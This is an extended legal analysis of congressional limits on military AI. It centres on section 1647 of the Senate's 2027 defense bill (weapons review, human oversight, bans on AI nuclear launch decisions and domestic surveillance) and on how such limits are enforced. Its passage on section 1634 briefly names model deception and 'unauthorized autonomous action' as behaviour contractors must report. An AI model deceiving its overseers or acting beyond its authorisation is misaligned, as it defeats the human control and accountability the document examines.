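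The law, reprinted by FindLaw, covers every agency holding people in an armed conflict, except the FBI and other federal law enforcement. The Pentagon must review the manual periodically to ensure the practices it describes do not involve "the use or threat of force", and must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding, but the law stayed in place throughout his first term.

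Congress left the technical work to the Army, which had already written the interrogation manual, and required everyone else to follow it. According to Human Rights First (2015), the manual permits only the 19 approaches it lists, so an interrogator may not use a technique merely because the manual doesn't prohibit it. Congress could likewise allow only the uses of AI in targeting that a published Pentagon manual describes. However, interrogation methods change slowly, while an AI targeting manual might need revising with every new model.

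### Guantánamo transfers and the Bergdahl exchange

Obama also ordered the Guantánamo prison closed within a year. Congress stopped him by restricting funding, and it renewed the restrictions in annual defense legislation. The restrictions barred the Pentagon from bringing detainees to the United States and set conditions for sending them to other countries. Obama objected repeatedly but did not bring the detainees to American prisons, and the prison was still open when he left office.

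President Obama broke one of the conditions Congress had set on detainee transfers. Under the fiscal 2014 authorization act, the secretary of defense could send a detainee abroad after making certain findings about the risk, but had to notify eight committees at least 30 days before the transfer. The appropriations act barred spending on any transfer that did not comply. Obama wrote in a signing statement that the transfer rules would violate the separation of powers "in certain circumstances".

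On May 31, 2014, the Pentagon sent five Taliban detainees to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier the Taliban had held for almost five years. The letters to the committees were dated the same day. Obama said he had worried about Bergdahl's health and had seen an opportunity, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

The Pentagon gave two main defenses when Congress's auditors asked about the exchange:

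- The secretary had made the required findings about risk. On the Pentagon's reading, that made the transfer lawful whether or not he had given notice.
- If the law did require notice here, it was unconstitutional as applied, because waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect American lives and service members.

In August, GAO rejected the first defense. Its *Department of Defense--Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found the text "clear and unambiguous" and said the Pentagon's reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon had spent $988,400 unlawfully, which also violated the Antideficiency Act, the general law against spending money Congress has not made available. GAO declined to judge the constitutional defense, saying this was not its role.

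The Pentagon's spokesman answered that the recovery was lawful and that the Justice Department agreed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*. No court resolved the disagreement. One detainee had challenged the transfer conditions earlier that year, but a judge ruled that he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

The ban on bringing detainees to the United States held, but the administration did not follow the notice rule when a soldier's life seemed to be at stake. The Pentagon's constitutional argument was much narrower than the one in the 2002 memo. The Pentagon accepted that Congress could regulate transfers in general and objected only to a delay in an emergency. Its narrowness makes the argument more persuasive and easier for a later president to reuse. The argument is less convincing as a reason to tell the committees nothing until the day of the exchange, since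 a few days' confidential warning might have been possible.

### The argument over preclusive power

Jackson did not list any preclusive powers in his steel seizure opinion. In the two articles of *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, Barron and Lederman (2008) searched constitutional history for them. They argued that lawyers had spent decades asking what a president may do when Congress is silent, and had neglected whether he may act when Congress has forbidden it.

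Barron and Lederman found little evidence from the founding era that Congress could not regulate military campaigns. Congress had often set terms for how the forces fought, and presidents generally accepted those limits, even in wartime, until the middle of the twentieth century. They did recognize one protected core of presidential power, which is that Congress may not take the president out of the chain of command, for example by giving the final decision on an operation to an officer he cannot overrule.

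Yoo read the history differently in *An Imperial Judiciary at War* (2006), his critique of *Hamdan*. He wrote that presidents have "exercised complete control over military strategy and tactics" and noted that they fought in Korea and Kosovo without authorization from Congress. In his view, Congress can restrain a president mainly by withholding money. Former president William Howard Taft had made a similar argument in 1916, when he wrote that Congress could not order the army to fight battles "on a certain plan".

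Yoo's practical argument has some force, because a legislature cannot foresee what a commander will face and cannot amend a law during a battle. His historical examples are weaker, because the presidents who acted without Congress's permission in Korea and Kosovo were not defying a statute that told them how to fight. Those wars are therefore poor evidence about Jackson's third category. Barron and Lederman's history also does not prove that presidents must obey statutory limits, because a president may obey one only to avoid a quarrel with Congress.

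The Supreme Court has upheld one modern claim of preclusive power in foreign affairs. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) concerned a 2002 law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace in their passports. Bush had objected to the law in a signing statement, and the State Department refused to comply. The Court ruled 6–3 for the executive because only the president may recognize foreign governments and their territory, and the law forced him to contradict his position on Jerusalem. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, said the Court had never before accepted a president's "direct defiance" of a statute in foreign affairs.

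*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) shows that a president can win in the third category of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* framework, where the president acts against the will of Congress. But Justice Kennedy's majority opinion concerned the power to recognize foreign governments, not war, and he cited *Little v. Barreme* to support the point that Congress's ordinary checks still apply in foreign affairs. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that Congress cannot restrict, but it did not settle how much of military command those powers include.

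### Two rules for the same drone

Congress could forbid the Pentagon to field any drone with a hunting mode, or it could allow the drone but require an operator to approve each tank before the drone attacks it.

Barron and Lederman's account supports both rules. Congress decides what equipment the forces have, and it may set standards for how soldiers behave. The approval rule would be open to challenge only if Congress also chose the approver, for instance by requiring consent from an official the president does not control.

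On Yoo's account, the approval rule is probably unconstitutional because when to fire at a tank is plainly a tactical decision. The fielding ban would be easier to defend, especially if Congress passed it before the Pentagon bought the drones and also refused to fund them. If the Pentagon already had thousands in warehouses, Yoo's side could argue that choosing among available weapons is also a tactical decision.

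Even under the moderate position that the Office of Legal Counsel took in 2009, the approval rule is more exposed to constitutional challenge than a fielding ban. Suppose enemy tanks are approaching an American battalion and the enemy jams the drones' data link. The drones can find the tanks but cannot receive approval to attack. A president who ordered them to attack anyway could repeat the Bergdahl defense almost word for word, arguing that the law was unconstitutional as applied because obeying it would lead to soldiers' deaths. A president could make the same claim in any battle with a broken link. A fielding ban applies months or years earlier, when officials are deciding what to buy and deploy, and a president who wanted to break it would need time, money and the cooperation of many people.

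Supporters of the approval rule can fairly reply that Congress already regulates what soldiers do in combat. Federal law makes it a crime to murder civilians or fire a nerve gas shell, and few people would call those laws an attempt to direct a campaign. A permanent rule that applies in every war looks more like these criminal laws than like an order to take a hill. But they mostly forbid acts that treaties already prohibit, and no treaty requires a person to approve each strike on a tank.

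Congress could make the approval rule safer by adding an exception for troops under attack who have lost contact with their drones. The exception would remove the president's best case for defying the law, but it would also let the drones choose their own targets in the conditions where the military most wants autonomy.

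## The AI provisions of the 2027 defense bill

Section 1647 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill would put a version of the Pentagon's weapons review into permanent law, extend it to some AI models used in targeting, and forbid three uses of AI. The bill neither bans fielding drones with a hunting mode nor sets an approval rule for them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026, and reported it on June 15 as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). According to Arms Control Today, the AI section largely follows a bill that senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. The committee's Republican majority accepted their language and added substantial parts of a bill by Senator Kelly.

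### Maximum use and human judgment

Section 1647 begins with a policy that the Pentagon should "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while providing "appropriate human oversight." This policy could matter in court as much as the limits that follow it. AI targeting now probably falls in Jackson's twilight zone, because Congress has said so little about it. If Congress enacted the policy, a government lawyer could argue that almost any new military use of AI falls in Jackson's first category, where presidential power is strongest, unless another clause forbade it.

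The secretary of defense would also have to:

- ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI;
- take deliberate steps to make the systems accurate;
- develop and deploy them in ways that promote an understanding of the technology;
- test them routinely throughout their lives;
- design them so that operators can detect unintended behavior and deactivate a system that misbehaves.

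Directive 3000.09 never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Section 1647 divides the term into two levels, which measure how dangerous a weapon is rather than how much a person must decide. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. A Level 2 weapon needs more testing than a Level 1 weapon, but the section does not require a person to choose its targets.

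The provisions on override are more concrete. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon during its mission, stop its use of force at any stage, and take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it. Each of these requirements applies only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could argue that an override is not appropriate for a drone it designed to fly without a data link. But the duty to keep a means of deactivating a misbehaving system has no such qualification, so a reviewer could insist on it.

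The Pentagon would also have to keep records of a weapon's target selection data, its decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for investigators to review an attack. Such records might be hard to keep for a large AI model, because even its developers may not be able to explain its outputs. Operators would have to take regular tests of their ability to identify targets by hand, and they would need a way to report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

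### Review, testing and incident reports

Section 1647 would keep most of the criteria in the Pentagon's existing review but change who applies them, though Arms Control Today describes it as codifying that review. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding. Section 1647 would require approval from only one, the under secretary for research and engineering or anyone else the secretary designates. That official would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff but would not have to follow the vice chairman's advice.

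In other ways the new review would be stricter. It would begin before prototyping, and each approval would expire after three years. Weapons that the Pentagon approved or exempted under the directive would need a new review. The deputy secretary could no longer waive the review, because a department directive cannot waive a statute. However, a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved, and the bill does not define how similar it must be.

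Under the bill, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, or a designee, must ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers would look for unexpected behavior, check resistance to cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a system after finding a fault. All twelve of the bill's testing requirements apply to Level 2 systems, but they apply to Level 1 systems only as far as they are relevant. Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

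The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modeled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. It would cover malfunctions, near misses, and cases in which a system selected a target that its commander did not intend, even if nobody fired. The repository could reveal a fault before it killed someone. The defense committees would receive an annual report until January 2037 on how the Pentagon was carrying out section 1647, but the bill does not give Congress direct access to the repository.

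### Exceptions and scope

Section 1647 exempts ten categories from its policy, its general duties and its review:

1. Operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to stop sudden or massed attacks.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
3. Cyber capabilities "reasonably judged to be non-lethal".
4. Unarmed platforms.
5. Unguided munitions.
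6. Munitions that an operator guides manually.
7. Mines.
8. Unexploded ordnance.
9. Systems that are not weapon systems.
10. Weapons that home in on a target an operator individually designated before or at launch, if the weapon does not have to choose among possible targets.

Most of these exceptions resemble exclusions in the directive. The cyber exception is narrower than the directive's exclusion, which covers all cyber capabilities. An AI model that attacked a hospital's power supply could therefore need review, if the rest of section 1647 applied to it.

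A separate clause limits the whole section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI "used in lethal targeting engagements" to help validate a target, decide whether to engage it, acquire it, or calculate how to attack it. The second category is the section's largest addition to existing rules, because a commercial model that helps select targets but is not part of an autonomous weapon probably needs no senior review today.

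Still, a model such as Claude might remain outside the review if it only suggested targets. The bill defines validation as confirming that a potential target meets the legal criteria for attack. The Pentagon could say that proposing candidates comes before validation, and that planning software falls under the ninth exception because it is not a weapon system. A critic could answer that a list of candidates plainly "supports" the decision about which to attack. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding "nomination" to the bill's list.

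### The three prohibitions

The secretary could not use AI or autonomy for three purposes, "[e]xcept as may be provided in another statute".

The first prohibited use is "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A ban would be much stronger than the policy statement Congress passed in 2024. It would cover the decision but not the advice behind it, so a model could still be used to warn the president of an incoming attack.

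The second clause forbids lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the bill leaves the meaning of "appropriate" so open, the clause does not ban any identifiable weapon. It would help a challenger mainly if the Pentagon had not considered human judgment at all.

The third concerns people in the United States, and summaries of it differ. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would ban using the technology "to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the US". Those words are in the clause, but so are several conditions. It forbids:

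- the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people "reasonably believed to be in the United States";
- the collection, querying or analysis of information about them "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", "regardless of the origin of the data used".

It then exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law".

The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would forbid monitoring "without a warrant obtained based on probable cause of a crime". The committee's version removes the reference to a warrant, so on its face it also covers monitoring with a warrant. However, the exemption for lawful activities removes most of that added breadth, and much of what the provision still bans is surveillance that is already illegal.

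The scope clause could weaken the surveillance ban further. It provides that systems not used in lethal weapons or lethal targeting "are not subject to the requirements of this section". If a ban counts as a "requirement", the surveillance ban applies only to AI used in lethal targeting, and very little domestic surveillance uses such AI. Courts try to avoid readings that make a clause useless, so a judge might decide that "requirements" means only the duties to review and test. But Congress would be relying on a judge to fix the ambiguity, and plaintiffs in this field struggle to get their cases heard.

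The opening exception for "another statute" has a different weakness because section 1647, unlike FISA since 2008, does not require the other statute to authorize the use expressly. A future administration could therefore argue that a resolution authorizing a war also authorized the uses of AI that the section bans. President Bush's lawyers made the same kind of argument about wiretapping.

### The wartime clause

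Section 1647 contains no waiver, but a clause near its end might prove broader than one. It provides that nothing in the section shall "be construed as preventing the lawful use of military capabilities" or the rapid development and deployment of AI capabilities in "a national security crisis", a military conflict or a war.

A waiver normally requires an official's signature, and section 1654 of the same bill sets further conditions. That section would bar the Pentagon from buying certain AI models until someone had tested whether they could help people make biological weapons. The secretary could waive the ban for a specific purchase or use, but only in writing and for a limited time, with other safeguards in place and notice to Congress within 30 days. The wartime clause in section 1647 has none of these conditions, and it does not define a crisis or name an official who decides that one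 exists.

The clause could matter as soon as the bill became law, since American forces have been fighting Iran for much of 2026. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that a three-month review of a new drone does not apply because it would prevent the drone's rapid deployment in a conflict. The best reply is that the clause only guides the interpretation of unclear passages, and the duty to review a weapon before fielding it is clear. This reply is weaker for vaguer duties, such as the duty to make systems accurate.

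The same clause describes the section as "temporary in nature", meant to last only until the technology needs less supervision. It sets no expiry date and no test for when the technology is mature, so the section would remain law until Congress repealed it. But this wording gives officials another argument for reading the limits loosely as AI improves.

### The hunting drone under the Senate text

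Under Directive 3000.09, the drone with a hunting mode is an autonomous weapon because the operator chooses a model of tank, a box on a map and a one-hour limit, but not individual tanks.

Section 1647 might not require a drone sent to find one model of tank to be reviewed as an autonomous weapon. Its definition excludes a weapon that would qualify "solely because it employs autonomous terminal guidance" to find and track "a target class" that an operator designated before or at launch. One model of tank is a target class, so the definition could exclude the drone. The bill would then create a gap in the directive it was meant to strengthen.

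The opposite reading is probably better. Terminal guidance usually means steering during the last part of a munition's flight, and a drone that searches for an hour does much more. The tenth exception also supports this reading. It covers only a target that an operator individually designated, and it would have little purpose if weapons that search for whole classes of target were already outside the definition. Even under the first reading, the targeting software might need review as an AI capability. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by replacing "target class" with "individual target".

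If the section does apply, the drone goes through these steps:

1. The Pentagon places it in Level 2, because a failure could kill people.
2. Before prototyping, the reviewing official checks that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. The box and the one-hour limit help it pass.
3. The official also checks that the design "can accommodate varying levels of human oversight without requiring redesign". The manufacturer would probably have to include a mode in which the operator approves each tank.
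4. Testers apply all twelve requirements, and lawyers complete an updated review before fielding.
5. Once the drone is in use, operators monitor it and the system keeps records of why it chose each target.

Commanders could then use the hunting mode without approving any tank individually. The third step still helps supporters of tighter control, because if a later Congress or secretary required approval of each target, the military would already own drones that could comply.

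### The phone-record search under the Senate text

The surveillance clause seems to describe exactly what the Pentagon security office wants to do with a city's purchased phone records. The model would track and profile people in the United States, and the clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data", which would include data from a broker.

However, the office could rely on the exemption for activities that follow applicable law, since no statute or Supreme Court decision clearly forbids the purchase. An opponent could argue that an activity is "in accordance with" the law only if some law provides for it, as FISA provides for wiretaps. That reading would make the clause a real limit, but the office would respond that anything the law does not forbid is in accordance with it. The office could also argue that the section does not cover its model because the model has nothing to do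 with lethal targeting.

The search would probably remain legal, and therefore a "lawful use" under the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The warrant wording in the Coons-Reed bill would have given opponents a better argument, because the office has no warrant. But that bill contains the same exemption for lawful activities, so restoring its wording would not be enough to stop the search. That would take a clause that forbids analyzing purchased location data without a court order and applies to every AI system the Pentagon uses.

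### How the committee changed the Coons-Reed bill

| Subject | Coons-Reed bill | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "Continuous and rigorous" | "Appropriate" |
| Approving official | Under secretary for research and engineering | The same official, or anyone the secretary designates |
| Weapons without continuous monitoring | Exempt if the secretary finds them safer than monitored ones and no defense committee objects within 30 days | No such exception |
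| Updated legal review before fielding | The under secretary may waive it temporarily in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest" | No waiver |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch | No AI decision to launch or detonate |
| People in the United States | No monitoring without a warrant, except lawful activities | No monitoring, except lawful activities |
| Testing | The same for all covered systems | Lighter for Level 1 systems |
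| Scope | AI capabilities generally | Lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting |
| Crisis or war | No general clause | The section does not prevent rapid deployment |
| Incident repository | None | Required |

The committee strengthened the bill in some ways by adding the repository and the record-keeping duties and by removing a waiver. It was probably right to drop the exception that depended on committee objections, which would have let one committee block a weapon without passing a law. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision on legislative vetoes almost certainly forbids that. But the narrower scope and the wartime clause affect every other provision, and together probably outweigh the additions.

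Other proposals from June 2026 dealt with parts of the same subject:

| Proposal | Main aim | Comparison with section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand bill | Ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons | Bans AI launch decisions but not AI targeting |
| Kelly bill, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam | Require human judgment in autonomous weapons' use of force | Contains substantial parts of it |
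| Schiff bill | Set design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Mostly leaves out semi-autonomous weapons |
| Slotkin bill | Regulate autonomous weapons and military AI | Is less specific about domestic surveillance |
| House defense bill | Have the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09 within a year | Puts review criteria in the statute itself |

The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" seems to come from Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026); it does not appear in the Coons-Reed bill. The committee's definition of the phrase includes the ability to intervene in or stop a weapon's use of force, again "when appropriate given system design". Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, has a wider reach because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons, many of which the military already uses.

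The House approach would leave more control with the Pentagon. An instruction to update a directive can make officials reconsider it, but the department writes the new version and can change it later.

### Other AI sections in the Senate bill

Section 1653 would give the secretary 180 days to issue regulations keeping the use of force under "a clear, accountable, and identifiable human chain of command". It would require that decisions to start or stop using force be attributable to people, and that investigators be able to identify who was responsible after an attack. Unlike section 1647, it covers all weapons and has no wartime clause.

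A strike can be attributed to a commander who did not choose the target. If the hunting drone destroyed a school bus, section 1653 would help ensure that some officer answered for launching the drone. That would give officers a reason to be careful, although an officer might fairly object to being blamed for a software error. To address part of this problem, the section would require exercises that test whether operators question a machine's output or simply trust it.

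Section 1653 also requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so Congress would be adopting whatever replacement the Pentagon later wrote. OpenAI's contract may work in a similar way.

Two other sections would affect AI companies directly. Section 1634 covers contractors that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either spend at least $1 billion on AI research or use a model from a company that does. These contractors would have to report thefts of models, attempts at sabotage, and worrying behavior by a model, including deception and "unauthorized autonomous action". They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, and the secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

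Section 1652 would bar the Pentagon from signing or renewing an AI contract unless the supplier disclosed what the system contains, including its "guardrail safety configurations and filters". Such disclosure might have helped in the Anthropic dispute, because it would let the Pentagon learn of a supplier's built-in restrictions before an operation. It would also be harder to call a restriction sabotage if the supplier had listed it in a required document.

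### Objections from both sides

Those who want tighter limits object mainly to the vague standard. A critic of similar language in Trump's June memorandum said that "[a]mbiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems" (Small Wars Journal 2026). The objection applies well to section 1647, which uses "appropriate" to describe both oversight and judgment and makes the appropriateness of an override depend on the system's design. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final bill.

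A commander could object that the section demands too much. Reviewing every older autonomous weapon, and repeating each review every three years, could occupy engineers needed for new ones. An AI model may change several times in three years, and the bill does not explain when an update becomes a different system. A testing office with a third of its former budget could delay reviews while an enemy with no such process keeps improving its drones.

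Both objections have merit because the section combines loose standards with detailed procedure. The Pentagon could conduct extensive reviews and keep detailed records without facing a clear limit on what it may build. A short rule, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search for targets without new instructions, would be easier to follow and to check, but it would work poorly for some weapons.

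The administration's policy is to adopt AI faster. Trump's memorandum also called for "maintaining rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal notes, did not specify who would conduct it. Section 1647 fits the policy of faster adoption fairly well, since it endorses maximum use and protects rapid deployment in wartime. The Pentagon might like the section's procedures less. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could not waive the new reviews and tests if the bill were enacted.

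### Where the bill stands

The House passed its own version of the bill 216–212 on July 22, eight days after the Senate bill stalled in the 50–46 vote (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Like their Senate colleagues, most House Democrats opposed the bill because of the Iran war. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said members who backed it were "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight".

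The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would require stricter voter identification, before sending the defense bill to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes to pass the act. Trump had announced that he would sign no other legislation until it reached him, although he signed a stopgap spending law in September. Attaching the act gave senators more reasons, unrelated to AI, to vote against the bill that contained the AI provisions.

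In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. By early December the bill had not become law. The leaders of the two armed services committees can negotiate a final text without a Senate vote on the committee's version, but both chambers must then pass the same bill. Some senators hope to add the renewal of Section 702 surveillance, which could lead members who want a warrant requirement to vote against the bill.

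A separate draft appropriations bill from November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would fund the military for the same fiscal year. Its *Explanatory Statement* recommends about $1.07 trillion, including nearly $92 billion above the president's discretionary request for priorities such as drones, munitions and shipbuilding. Section 1647 has no funding limitation, so a dispute over whether a drone had passed its review would not automatically stop the Pentagon from buying it. Congress could add such a limitation to the appropriations bill.

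If the defense bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it expires. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed and Smith will be in line to lead the two armed services committees. They could restore the requirement for "continuous and rigorous" oversight, remove the wartime clause, and apply the surveillance ban to all of the Pentagon's AI. They would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

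Waiting for a stronger law would also let the Pentagon keep approving weapons for its Autonomous Warfare Command under rules the department wrote itself. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027, but the annual defense bill often passes in December, so a new version might not become law until late that year.

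## How limits on the military are enforced

A law on military AI can be enforced only if someone notices when the Pentagon ignores it and has the power to respond. Judges often refuse to hear such disputes, so enforcement depends heavily on auditors, inspectors and Congress's control of spending.

### Suits by members of Congress

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete personal injury. Legislators who voted for a limit usually have no such injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members of Congress challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The law expressly allowed members to sue, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the six had lost political power, not a private right. The D.C. Circuit also found no standing in *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), when House members argued that the bombing of Yugoslavia violated the War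 Powers Resolution.

A current case tests whether members of Congress can enforce a funding limitation. Congress barred the Department of Homeland Security from spending money to keep members from entering immigration detention centers for oversight. In June 2025 the department began demanding seven days' notice, and twelve members it had turned away sued. Judge Jia Cobb blocked the policy, reasoning that the limitation gave each member a personal right to enter.

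The department reissued the policy in January 2026 and said it would use other money to fund it. Cobb blocked the policy again because the record showed that the annual appropriation still funded "various offices and employees" behind it, according to Roll Call's *Judge again blocks DHS policy on lawmaker detention center visits* (2026). The Pentagon could similarly try to switch funding sources if Congress restricted only one source of money for an AI weapon.

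In May the D.C. Circuit left Cobb's order in place while the government appealed, in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026). But Judge Rao, who also sat on the Anthropic panel, wrote that the government was "very likely" to win because the members lacked standing. She agreed to leave the order in place only because the government had not shown that surprise visits caused it irreparable harm.

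A whole chamber of Congress has a better claim to sue than individual members do. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that the House could sue over money the Trump administration had spent on a border wall without an appropriation. The ruling is weak authority because the Supreme Court later vacated it when the case became moot. The new Democratic majorities could authorize a similar suit over an AI weapon.

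### Soldiers and the victims of a strike

Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer, sued President Obama in 2016 over the campaign against the Islamic State. He argued that Congress had not authorized the war and that supporting it forced him to break his oath to defend the Constitution. A district judge found that he lacked standing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Smith v. Obama*, she reasoned that the president, not soldiers following orders, would be responsible for any violation of the War Powers Resolution. Courts had granted some soldiers standing during the Vietnam War, but Smith did not claim that he was deployed against his will or faced serious injury. The D.C. Circuit (2018) held that his appeal was moot.

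A soldier ordered to launch a forbidden drone could refuse and argue at a court-martial that the order was illegal, but she would risk prison if the military judge disagreed.

The judge in Smith's case also relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some decisions to the elected branches. The main modern precedent on military strikes arose from a 1998 missile attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. The owners sued over the destruction and over American allegations that they had ties to Osama bin Laden. The full D.C. Circuit held that the doctrine barred their claims (Griffith, 2010).

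The political question doctrine might not bar a claim that the Pentagon had broken a statute. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote separately in the Sudan case that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine to an alleged violation of a statute. A judge can decide whether an operator approved a target without deciding whether the attack was wise. Deciding whether the operator's judgment was "appropriate" would come much closer to reviewing military policy, which gives Congress a further reason to write a precise rule.

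### Contractors and people under surveillance

Companies can establish standing more easily because they can point to lost money. Anthropic got a ruling on the merits in both its cases, although it lost one. If the Army bought a forbidden drone, a rival that had offered a lawful one could argue that the violation cost it a sale. The rival would have fewer options if the Army used an "other transaction" agreement.

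A person under surveillance has the best chance of challenging it in court if prosecutors use the information. The cases on the Michigan bombing and on phone location records both reached the Supreme Court because defendants challenged evidence against them. The security office that profiles everyone near a naval base may never prosecute anyone, so the people in its files might not learn that they have a claim. Congress could require the office to notify them after a set period, with exceptions for active investigations.

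### Spending laws and the Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, applies the Antideficiency Act both to overspending and to spending that a statute prohibits, as in the Bergdahl exchange. An agency that violates the act must report the violation to the president and Congress. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but no one is known to have been prosecuted.

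Agencies can report Antideficiency Act violations years after they happen. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026) summarizes nine reports, including one that the Labor Department submitted in October 2024 about a violation in September 2017. In another case, the Army National Guard overspent its funds for bonuses and retention pay by $102 million, and the official responsible received verbal counseling. None of the nine summaries describes a willful violation. In a more serious dispute, the advocacy group Democracy Forward (2025) wrote to GAO about reports that the Pentagon had used research money to pay troops during the 2025 shutdown.

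The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has provided. It would apply if Congress funded an office to test AI weapons and the president refused to spend the money. The president may hold the funds for 45 days while asking Congress to cancel them, but must release them unless Congress agrees. If the president doesn't, the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), may sue, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*.

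Private groups may be unable to sue in the comptroller general's place. In *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (September 2025), the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid that was about to expire. The majority's preliminary view was that the 1974 act probably barred the suit by groups that expected the money. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the act disclaims any effect on the "claims or defenses of any party" in impoundment cases.

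A year later, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election, Trump announced that he would withhold more than $800 million. GAO told Congress that this was illegal (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). GAO has repeatedly found violations, but it had not sued the administration by mid-November, when Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, to lead the agency for 15 years. Democrats saw the choice as an attempt to avoid oversight (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). A Senate committee had advanced the nomination by December 1, but Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a planned vote on a group of nominees (Heckman, 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*).

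GAO's legal decisions are careful but slow. *GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025) studied 126 decisions about the conduct of the last three administrations and found no sign of partisan bias. Decisions took 436 days on average, though those on the most important subjects averaged 256. The executive branch treats the decisions as advisory. Agencies usually cooperate, but three times during Trump's first term an agency refused to give GAO the facts it asked for. GAO has statutory power to sue for records, but in the one case it brought, a court ruled in 2002 that GAO lacked standing.

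GAO asked the Pentagon in November 2024 whether it had misused money for a missile defense radar in Hawaii, and 21 months later issued a decision finding no violation. GAO's *Department of Defense—Missile Defense Agency—Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated* (2026) also repeats the rule that instructions in a spending law's explanatory documents bind an agency only if the law's text incorporates them. A limit on AI targeting that appeared only in a committee report would therefore not be legally binding.

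### Inspectors general, hearings and withheld money

Each large department has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can investigate more quickly than GAO and has closer access to the department's staff. Trump fired many inspectors general in 2025. A judge found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump's Illegal Impoundment* quotes a law professor who said the loss of independent inspectors general made GAO's work more important.

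The Pentagon's inspector general investigated Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and found that he had put the mission at risk. According to Army Times, the Pentagon called the report an exoneration because it also concluded that he had the authority to declassify the information. An inspector general can establish facts but cannot punish a secretary. The secretary can also stop an investigation that involves sensitive operations if he thinks national security requires it, but Congress must then receive notice.

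Congressional committees can question officials in public and subpoena documents, but an administration can delay its response. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021, after a change of president. The minority party usually cannot issue subpoenas, so Democrats will have more power to investigate when they take over the armed services committees in January.

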